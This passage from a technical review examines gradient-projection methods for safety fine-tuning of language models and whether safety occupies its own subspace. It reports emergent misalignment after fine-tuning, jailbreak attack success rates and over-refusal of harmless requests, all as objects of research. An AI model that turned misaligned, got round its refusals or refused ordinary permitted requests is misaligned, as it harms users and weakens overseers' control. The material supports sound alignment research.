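GRASP restricts training much less than the other two methods. In a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, the weights can change in 10,000 dimensions, and GRASP blocks one of them. Blocking a single input direction would block 100, and VETO blocks 250 input directions in a typical layer. TDGA at rank 1 confines changes to a single output direction, which would leave only 100 of the 10,000 dimensions available.

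Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested GRASP on a coding model with 32 billion parameters and asked it general questions 800 times. After ordinary fine-tuning, 59.1% of all answers were misaligned, or 4.0% when the researchers excluded incoherent ones. With GRASP, both figures were 0.0%, though finding no misaligned answers out of 800 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%. The model trained with GRASP still wrote vulnerable code for 92.3% of test prompts, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and 39.9% before fine-tuning.

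The method also worked, though less completely, on two other datasets with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training on bad medical advice made 2.7% of the coherent answers to general questions misaligned, and GRASP reduced this to 0.5%. Training on financial advice from right-leaning Reddit posts raised the probability of a right-leaning answer to unrelated political questions from 0.34 to 0.47, and GRASP reduced it to 0.40.

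GRASP projects the gradient before AdamW uses it, so the update can still include some movement along the blocked direction. The remaining movement was small in the medical experiment, where the average share of the update along that direction was 0.015 with GRASP and 0.718 with ordinary training. VETO avoids this movement entirely by projecting after the step.

The researchers did not test random directions, but a comparison with another direction gives some evidence that the choice of direction matters. They found this other direction using labelled examples of aligned and misaligned answers, and blocked it in the same way. After one epoch, 0.6% of the model's coherent answers were misaligned, but it had also learned less of the coding task. After two epochs, it had learned the task, but 3.3% of its coherent answers were misaligned.

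GRASP blocks the largest direction of an update, whereas TDGA relies on the largest directions, and Sun and Troitskii found shortcuts among the smallest. These results can all be correct because the size of a direction depends on the training data. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the largest direction will reveal an unwanted persona if the persona is the same in every example, is improbable under the original model, and is paired with a varied task. A weaker regularity that appears in only some examples may end up among the smaller directions. TDGA estimates its directions from clean data, so it doesn't need to identify which directions belong to the shortcut, as long as the data are in fact clean.

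The same conditions could cause trouble in safety fine-tuning. If the training data answers every harmful request with a refusal, refusal itself may be the most consistent pattern in the update. Blocking the largest direction could then remove the behaviour the trainers want to teach.

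## The view that projection protects abilities but does not choose how safety is learned

OGPSA and NSPO, the two main methods that apply projection to safety training itself, use it to protect abilities. Both were designed to lower the alignment tax, and both were judged by whether a model became safer while keeping its other skills. Neither was designed to control what the model bases its refusals on.

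### How OGPSA works

Sun and colleagues' method is called Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA). They treat part of the alignment tax as forgetting, but accept that it has other causes, such as poorly chosen training data.

The reference data are 200 helpful answers from a dataset called UltraFeedback and 200 correct answers from HaluEval, a dataset about factual errors. Training then repeats three steps:

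1. Compute one gradient on a small batch from each reference dataset, and turn the two gradients into directions of length one at right angles to each other.
2. For the next K training steps, remove these two directions from the safety gradient before updating the model.
3. Compute the reference gradients again, because they change as the parameters change.

OGPSA refreshed the directions every K steps, with K set to 30 for supervised fine-tuning and 5 for DPO. With 10,000 safety examples in batches of 128, three passes of supervised fine-tuning take about 234 steps and one pass of DPO takes about 78. OGPSA therefore refreshed the directions roughly 8 times during supervised fine-tuning and 16 times during DPO. At any moment, it blocks only two dimensions out of seven or eight billion.

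Sun and colleagues prove that the projected step is the steepest one allowed. To leave the reference losses unchanged to first order, a step must be at right angles to every reference gradient. Let v be any direction of length one that meets this condition. Split the safety gradient g into a part inside the reference subspace, g∥, and a part at right angles to it, g⊥. Since v is at right angles to everything in the subspace,

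g · v = g∥ · v + g⊥ · v = g⊥ · v

The lower this number, the faster the safety loss falls. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it cannot be lower than −|g⊥|, and it reaches that value only if v points in the direction OGPSA uses, exactly opposite to g⊥.

For example, suppose a model has three weights, the safety gradient is (3, 4, 2) and the reference gradient lies along the third weight. The projected gradient is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5. A small step against it lowers the safety loss at a rate of 5, compared with 3 for changing only the first weight and 4 for changing only the second. The proof doesn't depend on what the first two weights do. The steepest allowed step changes the second weight more than it changes the first, even if the second responds to alarming words.

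### Results by benchmark

Sun and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a publicly available safety dataset. GPT-4o-mini wrote the target answers, which were all refusals.

In the tables below, higher scores are better, and the first four rows measure safety. The XSTest row uses only that benchmark's unsafe prompts, so it measures refusals of harmful requests but not over-refusal. WildChat contains toxic messages from real users, and Stereotype contains requests about social groups. StrongReject measures resistance to two jailbreak methods that reword harmful requests. The other rows cover short factual questions (SimpleQA), difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU), precise instructions (IFEval), a general test of helpfulness and honesty (HHH), and language tasks with misleading changes to the text (AdvGLUE).

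Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Benchmark | Before | Supervised | With OGPSA | DPO | With OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, unsafe | 88.5 | 83.0 | 86.0 | 81.0 | 95.0 |
| WildChat | 15.8 | 50.0 | 47.0 | 42.8 | 38.4 |
| Stereotype | 89.9 | 89.1 | 92.5 | 70.3 | 75.9 |
| StrongReject | 56.6 | 97.3 | 94.8 | 97.7 | 85.9 |
| SimpleQA | 1.9 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| GPQA | 22.9 | 24.6 | 25.6 | 23.6 | 23.6 |
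| MMLU | 71.1 | 70.0 | 70.9 | 66.2 | 71.6 |
| IFEval | 67.3 | 57.1 | 60.3 | 41.2 | 63.8 |
| HHH | 86.6 | 87.9 | 89.2 | 77.9 | 83.7 |
| AdvGLUE | 46.3 | 41.9 | 43.6 | 33.2 | 49.6 |

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Benchmark | Before | Supervised | With OGPSA | DPO | With OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, unsafe | 65.5 | 87.0 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 94.5 |
| WildChat | 16.0 | 64.2 | 57.6 | 41.4 | 49.4 |
| Stereotype | 96.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 99.2 |
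| StrongReject | 44.8 | 90.5 | 87.4 | 63.6 | 72.6 |
| SimpleQA | 3.3 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| GPQA | 34.2 | 34.2 | 34.7 | 31.3 | 34.5 |
| MMLU | 73.5 | 72.0 | 73.2 | 73.4 | 72.8 |
| IFEval | 64.3 | 57.3 | 63.0 | 63.2 | 63.4 |
| HHH | 88.8 | 88.3 | 90.0 | 87.5 | 90.7 |
| AdvGLUE | 77.6 | 69.5 | 69.7 | 74.6 | 74.1 |

With supervised fine-tuning, OGPSA improved all six ability scores on both models but lowered the safety scores on WildChat and StrongReject by 2 to 7 points.

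The largest benefit came with DPO on Llama, where ordinary training did serious damage. IFEval fell from 67.3 to 41.2 without projection but only to 63.8 with it. Projection also raised XSTest from 81.0 to 95.0 but lowered StrongReject from 97.7 to 85.9. The projected model refused more of the plainly worded harmful requests but resisted disguised ones less well. A model that relied heavily on a request's wording would show this pattern. However, a model also scores better on StrongReject when it is less able to carry out a harmful request, so the damage from ordinary DPO may have inflated the score of 97.7.

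When Sun and colleagues added projection to DPO, all four safety scores rose on Qwen. When they ran supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, projection raised the IFEval score from 51.9 to 64.0 on Qwen and from 43.3 to 57.7 on Llama. The StrongReject score rose slightly on Qwen, from 95.5 to 97.1, but fell on Llama, from 99.9 to 94.5.

Sun and colleagues summarise these results as an average gain, which went from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama in the two-stage runs. This is the average relative change from the original model over the ten benchmarks, so a benchmark with a very low starting score can dominate it. Llama's rise from 1.9% to 2.9% on SimpleQA, for example, counts as a gain of about 50%. SimpleQA accounts for OGPSA's entire lead over ordinary training in three of the six comparisons: supervised fine-tuning on both models and the two-stage run on Llama. Sun and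 colleagues advise readers to rely mainly on the individual scores.

The same problem affects the comparison with GPM, the continual-learning method that stores each layer's main inputs. In supervised fine-tuning of Qwen, the average gain was 39.1% for OGPSA, 32.6% for GPM and 33.9% for ordinary training. Without SimpleQA, these figures become 42.5%, 43.8% and 46.2%, so OGPSA drops from first place to last. GPM scored slightly lower than OGPSA on most benchmarks but slightly higher on WildChat, where the low starting score of 16% magnifies small differences. The individual scores suggest that the two methods perform similarly except on SimpleQA, where GPM protected performance much less.

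### Refreshing the directions

Refreshing the reference directions matters a great deal, even in a run as short as 78 steps. The next table shows DPO on Qwen.

| Refresh | StrongReject | SimpleQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 63.6 | 1.6 | 73.4 | 63.2 |
| Every 2 steps | 80.6 | 3.5 | 72.4 | 59.9 |
| Every 5 steps | 72.6 | 3.4 | 72.8 | 63.4 |
| Every 10 steps | 65.0 | 2.9 | 72.9 | 61.9 |
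| Never | 65.1 | 1.5 | 74.9 | 60.8 |

Using directions computed once at the start left the SimpleQA score as low as it was without projection. Frequently refreshing the directions restored the SimpleQA score and also raised the StrongReject score by up to 17 points.

The proof does not explain this gain in safety. A projected step lowers the safety loss more slowly than an ordinary one, so at best it should reach the same level of safety later. The projection may have led training to a different solution that generalises better to reworded requests, which would count against the view that it only protects abilities. The gain could also be a side effect of how the optimiser or DPO responds to the altered gradient. Benchmark scores cannot distinguish these explanations.

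A jailbreak test on Qwen gave similar results. I-GCG searches for a string of text that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. Its success rate was 82% against the original model, 32% after supervised fine-tuning (26% with OGPSA), and 54% after DPO (24% with OGPSA). Sun and colleagues call this an initial stress test and say that attacks tailored to OGPSA and attacks over several turns still need testing.

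OGPSA increased the time for supervised fine-tuning from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, although it processed only 11% more text. Fine-tuning on safety data mixed with 10,000 ordinary examples took 4 hours 5 minutes. The mixture preserved the SimpleQA score about as well as OGPSA did, but its StrongReject score was 70.4, compared with 87.4 for OGPSA.

### NSPO and reinforcement learning

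*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applies projection to reinforcement learning. Its method, NSPO, builds on GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. In NSPO, the score comes from Llama Guard 4, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe.

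Before training, NSPO runs the original model on 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and code. For each layer, it collects the inputs at every token as the columns of a matrix K. It then uses the same kind of projection as GPM, so any change Δ to the layer's weights must satisfy ΔK = 0, and the layer's outputs for these inputs do not change.

Changes with this property lie in what Niu and colleagues call the null space of K. To find it, they compute KKᵀ, which has the same null space but is much smaller, since there are far more tokens than input dimensions. They then split KKᵀ into directions at right angles to one another, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the general data use it. The directions with eigenvalues of practically zero form the columns of Û, and training replaces each layer's gradient G with

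G̃ = GÛÛᵀ

The protection is approximate in practice, because eigenvalues are almost never exactly zero and NSPO treats any value up to 0.0005 as zero. Unlike OGPSA, NSPO computes its directions only once. This works because each layer's inputs on the general data stay nearly the same as long as the earlier layers' responses to that data do.

NSPO also drops the KL penalty, which Niu and colleagues argue pulls the model back towards its original, less safe behaviour. In their tests, GRPO without the penalty became much safer but lost general ability, while GRPO with the penalty kept its ability but became less safe. NSPO avoided most of both losses.

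The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first three rows give the percentage of harmful responses, so lower is better. The other rows measure ability, so higher is better. W-DOOR combines refusal training with training the model to unlearn harmful answers, and BFPO is a preference method that balances safety against helpfulness.

| Benchmark | Before | W-DOOR | BFPO | NSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
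| HarmBench | 13.8 | 0.5 | 11.3 | 0.5 |
| SORRY-Bench | 41.9 | 15.0 | 34.3 | 19.5 |
| ALERT | 8.6 | 3.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| AlpacaEval (instructions) | 94.4 | 76.0 | 95.2 | 94.3 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 81.7 | 57.9 | 83.9 | 82.0 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 74.8 | 37.2 | 74.6 | 75.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 24.1 | 22.2 | 24.4 | 24.1 |

NSPO made models about as safe as W-DOOR did, without the large loss of mathematical ability. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it cut harmful responses from 34.2% to 16.8% on SORRY-Bench and from 7.5% to 0.2% on HarmBench. The model's largest loss of ability was 2.9 points, on AlpacaEval.

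Niu and colleagues trained NSPO on about 11,000 examples, or 40% of PKU-SafeRLHF, but trained the competing methods on the full dataset. Training NSPO on the full dataset only reduced harmful responses on SORRY-Bench from 21.8% to 20.7%. So NSPO needs little data, but projection may not be the reason. Ordinary GRPO might also have stopped improving after 11,000 examples. Training can also finish quickly when a model learns something simple, such as opening with a refusal.

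### Which shortcuts protection can rule out

Protecting helpfulness should at least discourage the shortcut of refusing every request. Blanket refusal fits the safety objective of both methods, because OGPSA's safety data contain only refusals and a classifier that checks only for harm will always accept a refusal. But it would ruin the model's answers to ordinary questions, so an update that made refusals more likely everywhere would have a component along OGPSA's helpfulness gradient, and projection would remove that component. The projected models' scores on IFEval and AlpacaEval confirm that they still answer ordinary requests.

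One test of OGPSA suggests that the method may work largely by discouraging blanket refusal. When Sun and colleagues replaced both reference datasets with 200 school mathematics problems, Qwen's SimpleQA score after supervised fine-tuning was 3.4%, close to the 3.6% with the usual reference data and far above the 0.8% without projection. Solving mathematics problems requires few of the facts that SimpleQA tests, so perhaps the projection preserved a general readiness to answer. But reference data from UltraFeedback alone, which also consist of ordinary answers, raised the score only to 1.2%, so that readiness cannot be the whole explanation.

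A rule about alarming words is harder to exclude, because it changes the model's behaviour only on requests that contain them. Suppose 2 of the 200 helpful examples are questions like "How do I kill a frozen program?" An update that taught the model to refuse such questions would raise the loss on those two examples. But OGPSA protects only the average loss over the batch, to which they contribute 1%. A small improvement on the other 198 examples could cancel the increase, and the projection would then leave the update unchanged. If none of the 200 examples contains an alarming word, the update may not conflict with the protected loss.

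The same applies to learning a stock phrase. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah et al., 2026) trained models to answer harmful requests with either a fixed refusal or a fixed, unrelated sentence. The models learned both almost perfectly within about 100 steps, and gave the same sentence to harmful requests they had not seen in training. Learning a fixed refusal therefore resembles learning an arbitrary string, and need not involve learning why a request is harmful.

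The researchers also compared gradients in the final layer of Llama-3-8B. The gradient for a fixed refusal was eight times as long as the gradient for natural answers that responded safely to each request, and the cosine between the two was −0.05. If the gradient for ordinary helpful answers were equally close to a right angle with the fixed-refusal gradient, blocking its direction would leave more than 99% of the progress on the fixed refusal. This is a rough estimate, since the natural answers were responses to harmful requests and the measurement covered one layer at the start of training.

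NSPO's stricter protection could even favour a rule based on alarming words. Suppose a layer's input for a harmful request is (0.8, 0.6), where the first number reflects the request's purpose and the second reflects an alarming word. Ordinary requests also have purposes, so the general data use the first direction and NSPO blocks updates along it. If the general data, which cover common sense, mathematics and code, don't contain the alarming word, the second direction stays open. Training can then change only how the layer responds to the word. In a real model, the features that identify a harmful purpose may be partly separate from those that ordinary requests use, so the effect could be weaker or absent. But projecting updates onto rarely used directions gives no general reason to expect the model to learn the intended mechanism.

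Niu and colleagues report no scores for harmless requests that sound dangerous, and XSTest's unsafe prompts cannot measure over-refusal in OGPSA. The published results therefore don't rule out that both methods teach the model to react to alarming words.

### Projection aimed at over-refusal

Projection can affect a safety shortcut when researchers target that shortcut. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces GOAL, a method for reducing over-refusal during safety training. The 500 training examples consist of 200 harmful requests with refusals, 200 ordinary requests with helpful answers, and 100 harmless requests that sound dangerous, also with helpful answers.

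The researchers found that the gradients from harmful examples point in similar directions. These gradients are also closer to the gradient for refusing an alarming but harmless request than to the gradient for answering it. Learning to refuse harmful requests can therefore make the model refuse harmless ones too. GOAL finds the ten main directions of the harmful gradients and removes them from the gradients of the 100 alarming but harmless examples, leaving the harmful gradients unchanged. GOAL also adds a loss that separates the model's activations for harmful and harmless requests.

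Chen and colleagues also tested the projection without this second part. The table gives the percentage of harmless requests that models answered, averaged over five over-refusal benchmarks.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Projection only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 76.0 | 82.8 | 85.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 85.5 | 87.4 | 90.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | 84.0 | 86.8 | 89.7 |

Ordinary fine-tuning used the same kinds of examples as projection alone, so the benefit of projection does not come just from adding harmless requests to the data. Safety scores under the two methods were within one point of each other. On OKTest, a benchmark that supplied none of the training examples, projection raised the score from 74.7% to 85.3% on Gemma but made no difference on Llama-2-13B.

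The reason the projection helps is less clear. According to the analysis, the gradients from harmful examples cause over-refusal, but GOAL does not change them because weakening them might make the model less safe. Its proof shows that the harmless examples no longer push the model along the main refusal directions, while the harmful examples still do.

GOAL is evidence against the strongest version of this view, that projection cannot influence how a model learns safety. But GOAL needs labelled examples of the shortcut, whereas OGPSA and NSPO need only examples of the abilities to preserve. GOAL also measures a change in behaviour, which could come from a better understanding of purpose or from a more detailed set of rules about wording.

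### Evidence from inside the model

No published study appears to have traced which internal computation produces refusals in a model trained with OGPSA or NSPO. The closest evidence is from Niu and colleagues, who plotted changes in Qwen's parameters and activations using t-SNE, which projects high-dimensional data into two dimensions. NSPO changed the parameters more than GRPO did, with or without a KL penalty, and shifted the activations for safety prompts further. On general prompts, NSPO shifted the activations about as much as GRPO with the penalty and less than GRPO without it. These plots suggest that the model learned something different under NSPO than under GRPO, but they do not show what it now uses to recognise harm.

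Niu and colleagues also ranked the tokens in an example by how much each contributed to an update. After projection, tokens relevant to safety contributed more, which they take as evidence that the method is explainable. But the same would happen if the model were learning to react to alarming words.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) shows one way to test this more directly. It examines models from four families after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, DPO and several modified versions of safety training. It estimates a refusal direction in every layer of each model from activations at the last token of 1,000 harmful and harmless prompts, then checks whether the supervised model's direction still controls refusal after further training. If adding the old direction no longer has an effect, the model may have stopped using any single direction for refusal, or it may have switched to a different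 one. The old direction still worked after most of the training methods.

Researchers could use the same test to compare a model trained with OGPSA to one trained without it. If the old refusal direction worked equally well in both, projection would probably have changed little about how the model refuses. If it worked in only one, they could use activation patching to find out whether the new mechanism responds to a request's purpose or to its wording, as Nguyen and colleagues did for ordinary safety training.

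This test is worth running on OGPSA because its safety data consist entirely of refusals written by one model. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) finds that training on very similar refusals can produce a refusal mechanism that lies almost entirely along one direction, which makes it easier for an attacker to remove. OGPSA's two blocked directions come from helpful and factual answers, so blocking them does little to make training spread refusal over more directions.

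## Whether shortcuts have directions of their own that can be found

Blocking a shortcut works only if researchers can find the directions it uses and the intended mechanism doesn't need them. Most of the evidence comes from a related dispute about whether safety as a whole has its own subspace. Fine-tuning a safe model for another purpose, even on harmless data, often makes it less safe. If safety had its own subspace, developers could keep later training updates out of it with little downside.

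### Evidence that safety shares its directions

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion parameters. They subtracted the weights of each base model from those of its aligned version, which the developer had trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In each layer, they used the main output directions of this difference, U, as the candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful answers, and kept only the part of the weight change ΔW that lay inside the subspace, UUᵀΔW.

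The subspace contained the same share of the harmful change as of the mathematical one, and no more of either than a random subspace of the same size did. A subspace specific to safety should have contained more of the harmful change.

The part inside the subspace did have a larger effect on behaviour. The table shows how much of the full effect of fine-tuning remained when the researchers kept a quarter of the directions. For mathematics, the effect is the rise in accuracy on GSM8K. For harm, it is the rise in the average score, on a scale of 1 to 5, that GPT-4o-mini gave to answers to harmful requests.

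| Model | Mathematics, main directions (%) | Mathematics, random directions (%) | Harm, main directions (%) | Harm, random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35 | 17 | 39 | 20 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 43 | 21 | 46 | 19 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 27 | 18 | 35 | 4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 40 | 30 | 36 | 10 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0 | 14 | 32 | 12 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training has a strong effect in these directions, whether useful or harmful. The results for the two smallest models fit this conclusion well. In the three larger ones, the main directions beat random directions by a much wider margin for harm than for mathematics, which suggests that they are partly specific to safety. But the figures for mathematics are imprecise. In Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuning raised accuracy by only 7 points, so a difference of one point is 14% of the effect.

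The researchers also tried using the alignment subspace as a defence. They made a fifth of the mathematics data harmful answers, then removed the part of the resulting change that lay inside the subspace. Harmfulness fell about as fast as when they removed random directions, but mathematical accuracy fell faster.

Finally, they measured how much the main directions of different weight changes overlap, on a scale from 0 for subspaces at right angles to 1 for identical ones. The change from training on harmful answers overlapped most with the change from training on math. If safety had its own subspace, the harmful change should have overlapped most with the alignment change, because training on harmful answers undoes alignment. The same pattern appeared in every layer, and the results also held for a model they had made safer with DPO.

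Alignment teaches a model much more than safety, so Ponkshe and colleagues repeated the tests with base models they had trained only on safe answers. The results were similar, but this training had not worked very well. It lowered Llama-2-7B's harmfulness score from 4.27 to 3.54, while the developer's aligned version scored 1.74. The main directions of such a weak change may reveal little about what makes a model safe.

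### Evidence from the gradient of a refusal

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They report that safety gradients lie in a low-rank subspace, that gradients for other tasks spread over many more dimensions, and that the two often conflict. Their method, safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), removes the parts of the task gradient that conflict with the safety subspace. They report that SPF maintained task performance and nearly all of the model's original safety, even when the training data were adversarial.

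*Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by several of the same researchers, defines the safety gradient as the gradient for a refusal, such as "Sorry, I can't help you" in answer to a question about bypassing security checks. In each weight matrix, the 20 main directions of this gradient held 86% of its energy in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 95% in Qwen2.5-7B. The gradient's directions also overlapped strongly with those of the average gradient over 256 refusals.

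Training on a single refusal was enough to undo the damage from training on harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 95.5% of harmful requests after training on 100 harmful answers, and with none after ten passes over the one refusal. Qwen2.5-7B went from 98.8% to 10.0%, slightly below its original 12.1%. In models that had also learned a useful task, performance on that task barely changed.

The low rank of safety gradients may be due more to the examples' length than to their subject. In each layer, the gradient for one example is a sum of δxᵀ terms, one for each token, so its rank cannot exceed the number of tokens. A question and refusal with 30 tokens can produce at most 30 independent directions, whatever they are about, so it is not surprising that 20 of them hold most of the energy. A mathematics solution with 300 tokens could produce up to 300. The published figures cover only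 refusals, and a comparison with short answers to harmless questions would show whether safety gradients have unusually low rank.

The same doubt applies to *ASCENT* (2026), a newer method that also represents safety by a few directions. Its main theorem gives the low-rank update that improves safety fastest for a given size, built from the directions in which the safety gradient is largest. But the same mathematics would give the best low-rank update for any other objective.

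The direction that repairs a model could itself be a shortcut. In a test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, examples of general refusals reduced compliance with harmful requests from 95.2% to between 0.0% and 0.3%, while examples about a particular kind of harm reduced it to between 0.6% and 16.4%. One of these specific examples explained that cracking WiFi passwords may be illegal, without first apologising or declining. The most effective examples may therefore have restored the habit of opening with a refusal, which is the shallow alignment that Qi and colleagues described. The tests of useful behaviour covered general knowledge, mathematics, summaries, database queries and conversation, so they would not show whether the model refuses harmless questions that contain alarming words.

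### Evidence from protecting responses to harmful prompts

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, found that projection could preserve safety at almost no cost to the new task. Their method, GuardSpace, has two parts:

- The starting point for training consists of the parts of each weight matrix that matter least for the model's responses to harmful prompts. GuardSpace trains only these parts and freezes the rest.
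- A projection keeps each layer's response to harmful prompts the same throughout training. This is the calculation that GPM uses to protect an old task, with harmful prompts in place of the old data.

The table shows what each part contributed when the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples, which made up 10% of the data.

| Training | Harmful answers (%) | Mathematics accuracy (%) |
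|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 13.8 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 56.0 | 23.8 |
| Special starting point only | 52.0 | 28.6 |
| Projection only | 5.2 | 26.2 |
| Both | 3.6 | 28.0 |

The special starting point relies on separating safety-relevant weights from irrelevant ones, and on its own it hardly made the model safer. Nearly all of the safety improvement came from the projection, which only requires that mathematics training can make enough progress outside the directions that harmful prompts use. The projection's success therefore does not show that those directions are specific to safety.

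The protection extended to harmful prompts not used to build the projection. With a projection built from 120 prompts, 24.8% of answers were still harmful, but with more than 220 prompts the figure fell to between 4% and 6%. Prompts from different safety datasets worked about equally well. The method may protect the model's responses to text in general, so a projection built from harmless prompts would be a useful comparison.

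### A direction back to earlier behaviour

*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) identifies a single direction from a model's training history. It proposes that the first, largest phase of training has a lasting influence, and that alignment moves the model only a short distance from the behaviour that phase produced. Later fine-tuning tends to move the model back. The identified direction, called the reversion direction, points from the aligned model's activations towards this earlier behaviour.

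The model's activations began to drift in the reversion direction almost immediately. The cosine between the drift and this direction was 0.43 after one update and 0.65 after 20. Blocking movement along the direction lowered the rate of harmful behaviour from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss of performance on the new task.

This is evidence that the direction contributes to the loss of safety, but the paper explicitly does not claim to have found a unique safety direction. If the blocking had only removed the drift, the final cosine would have been about zero. It was −0.21, so the model had moved somewhat in the opposite direction, which could itself have made it safer.

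The comparison with random directions is also easy to pass. All 24 measured cosines were higher than 99% of those for random directions, but in a space with 4,096 dimensions, for example, a cosine of about 0.04 is enough for that. Almost any direction that matters to the model would have a higher one. A better comparison would block another direction that activations often move along but that has no known connection to safety.

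### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of a safety direction.

| Work | Where the directions come from |
|---|---|
| Ponkshe and colleagues | The weight change from a base model to its aligned or safety-trained version |
| SPF and *Safety at One Shot* | The gradient for a refusal |
| GuardSpace | Each layer's inputs when the model reads harmful prompts |
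| *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* | The difference between earlier and later behaviour, measured in activations |

These directions need not coincide, so one kind can be useful for preserving safety even if another is not.

A subspace also contains the opposite of every direction in it, so the change that would exactly undo alignment lies in the same subspace as alignment itself. The alignment subspace could therefore be important for safety even though Ponkshe and colleagues find that harmful training is especially effective there. Their evidence against a separate safety subspace is that mathematics training is also more effective there, most clearly in the two smallest models.

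*AsFT* starts from the same kind of weight difference but reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It reports that moving a model along the alignment direction largely preserves safety, while moving it at right angles to that direction quickly damages safety, so its method penalises the second kind of movement. *GuardSpace* tested AsFT on three tasks and found that it reduced the average share of harmful answers from 40.5% to 8.1%, while task accuracy stayed at about 68%. This contradicts the prediction that methods based on such directions must lose about as much usefulness as they gain in safety.

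The choice of measure matters for activations too, because two groups of activations can vary along exactly the same directions and still be easy to tell apart if their averages differ. Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful prompts and mathematics problems activate many of the same main directions, and conclude that safety has no linear region of its own. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) builds its safety subspace mainly from the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless inputs, and the probes discussed earlier also depend on such differences. A linear classifier can therefore detect harmfulness from a model's activations even though harmful and harmless prompts share most of their directions.

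Averages over a whole layer may also hide separation in smaller parts of the model. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) measures the angle between safety gradients and general-ability gradients in each attention head, and argues that the conflict is concentrated in some heads. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can change the layer where researchers find the refusal direction. In a Llama-2 model trained on medical data, adding the original direction at the new layer reduced the success rate of an automated attack from 31% to 4%. A comparison at one fixed layer could have missed that the direction still worked.

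Differences in testing make it hard to tell how much each factor contributes. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that studies of safety-preserving methods use different layers, training settings, harmful questions and judges.

GuardSpace and AsFT show that developers can often preserve refusals while a model learns an unrelated task, but the results of Ponkshe and colleagues are a good reason not to assume that the directions involved are used only for safety.

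### What carries over to shortcuts

All these methods protect safety that a model already has while it learns something else. Blocking a shortcut requires a finer distinction between two ways of learning to refuse, such as responding to a request's harmful purpose and responding to its alarming words. Mathematics problems and harmful requests are different kinds of text that call for different answers, whereas the purpose and the alarming words are part of the same text and both lead to a refusal. Evidence that safety can be separated from mathematics is therefore only weak evidence that the intended mechanism can be separated from a shortcut. Overlap is more worrying, because two ways of refusing probably have more in common than refusing and solving equations.

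Methods that protect refusals may also protect shortcuts. Suppose a model already refuses to explain how to kill a frozen program. The layer inputs for that question probably resemble those for some harmful prompts, so GuardSpace would tend to preserve the mistaken refusal.

More direct evidence suggests that shortcuts partly overlap with the intended mechanism. The activation direction for alarming words also contributed to justified refusals. However, GOAL still reduced over-refusal by projecting gradients, so the overlap does not rule out a useful projection.

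Even if the right direction is found, blocking it might not be enough to prevent a shortcut. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examines models whose weights the researchers had edited along one direction, to make them refuse less or answer more briefly. Further fine-tuning could bring back the original behaviour without reversing the edit. It had evidently produced the behaviour in another way, and a blocked shortcut could return in the same way.

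### Finding a shortcut that nobody has identified

Training data may not contain enough information to distinguish a shortcut from the intended mechanism. Suppose a layer has two inputs, one for a harmful purpose and one for alarming words. If every harmful training request scores 1 on both and every harmless one scores 0 on both, all the gradients lie along the diagonal (1, 1). The gradients therefore can't reveal which input is the shortcut, and blocking the diagonal would prevent the layer from learning to refuse. The question about killing a frozen program scores (0, 1), so including it would separate the two inputs. But trainers would probably add it only if they already suspected the word "kill" was a problem.

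Researchers often look for directions using contrastive pairs, which are examples that differ mainly in the property of interest. They average the model's activations over each side of the pairs and subtract one average from the other. As *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* points out, this method is impossible to use if a model misbehaves on only a few inputs and nobody knows which ones.

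The resulting direction can also represent something other than the intended contrast. *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* compares two directions, one for telling a model that a human will grade its answer and one for telling it that a computer will. Their cosine similarity was about 0.8, so about 64% of each direction's squared length lies along the other. Both may mostly represent being graded, whether by a human or a computer.

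### An experiment with vampires and werewolves

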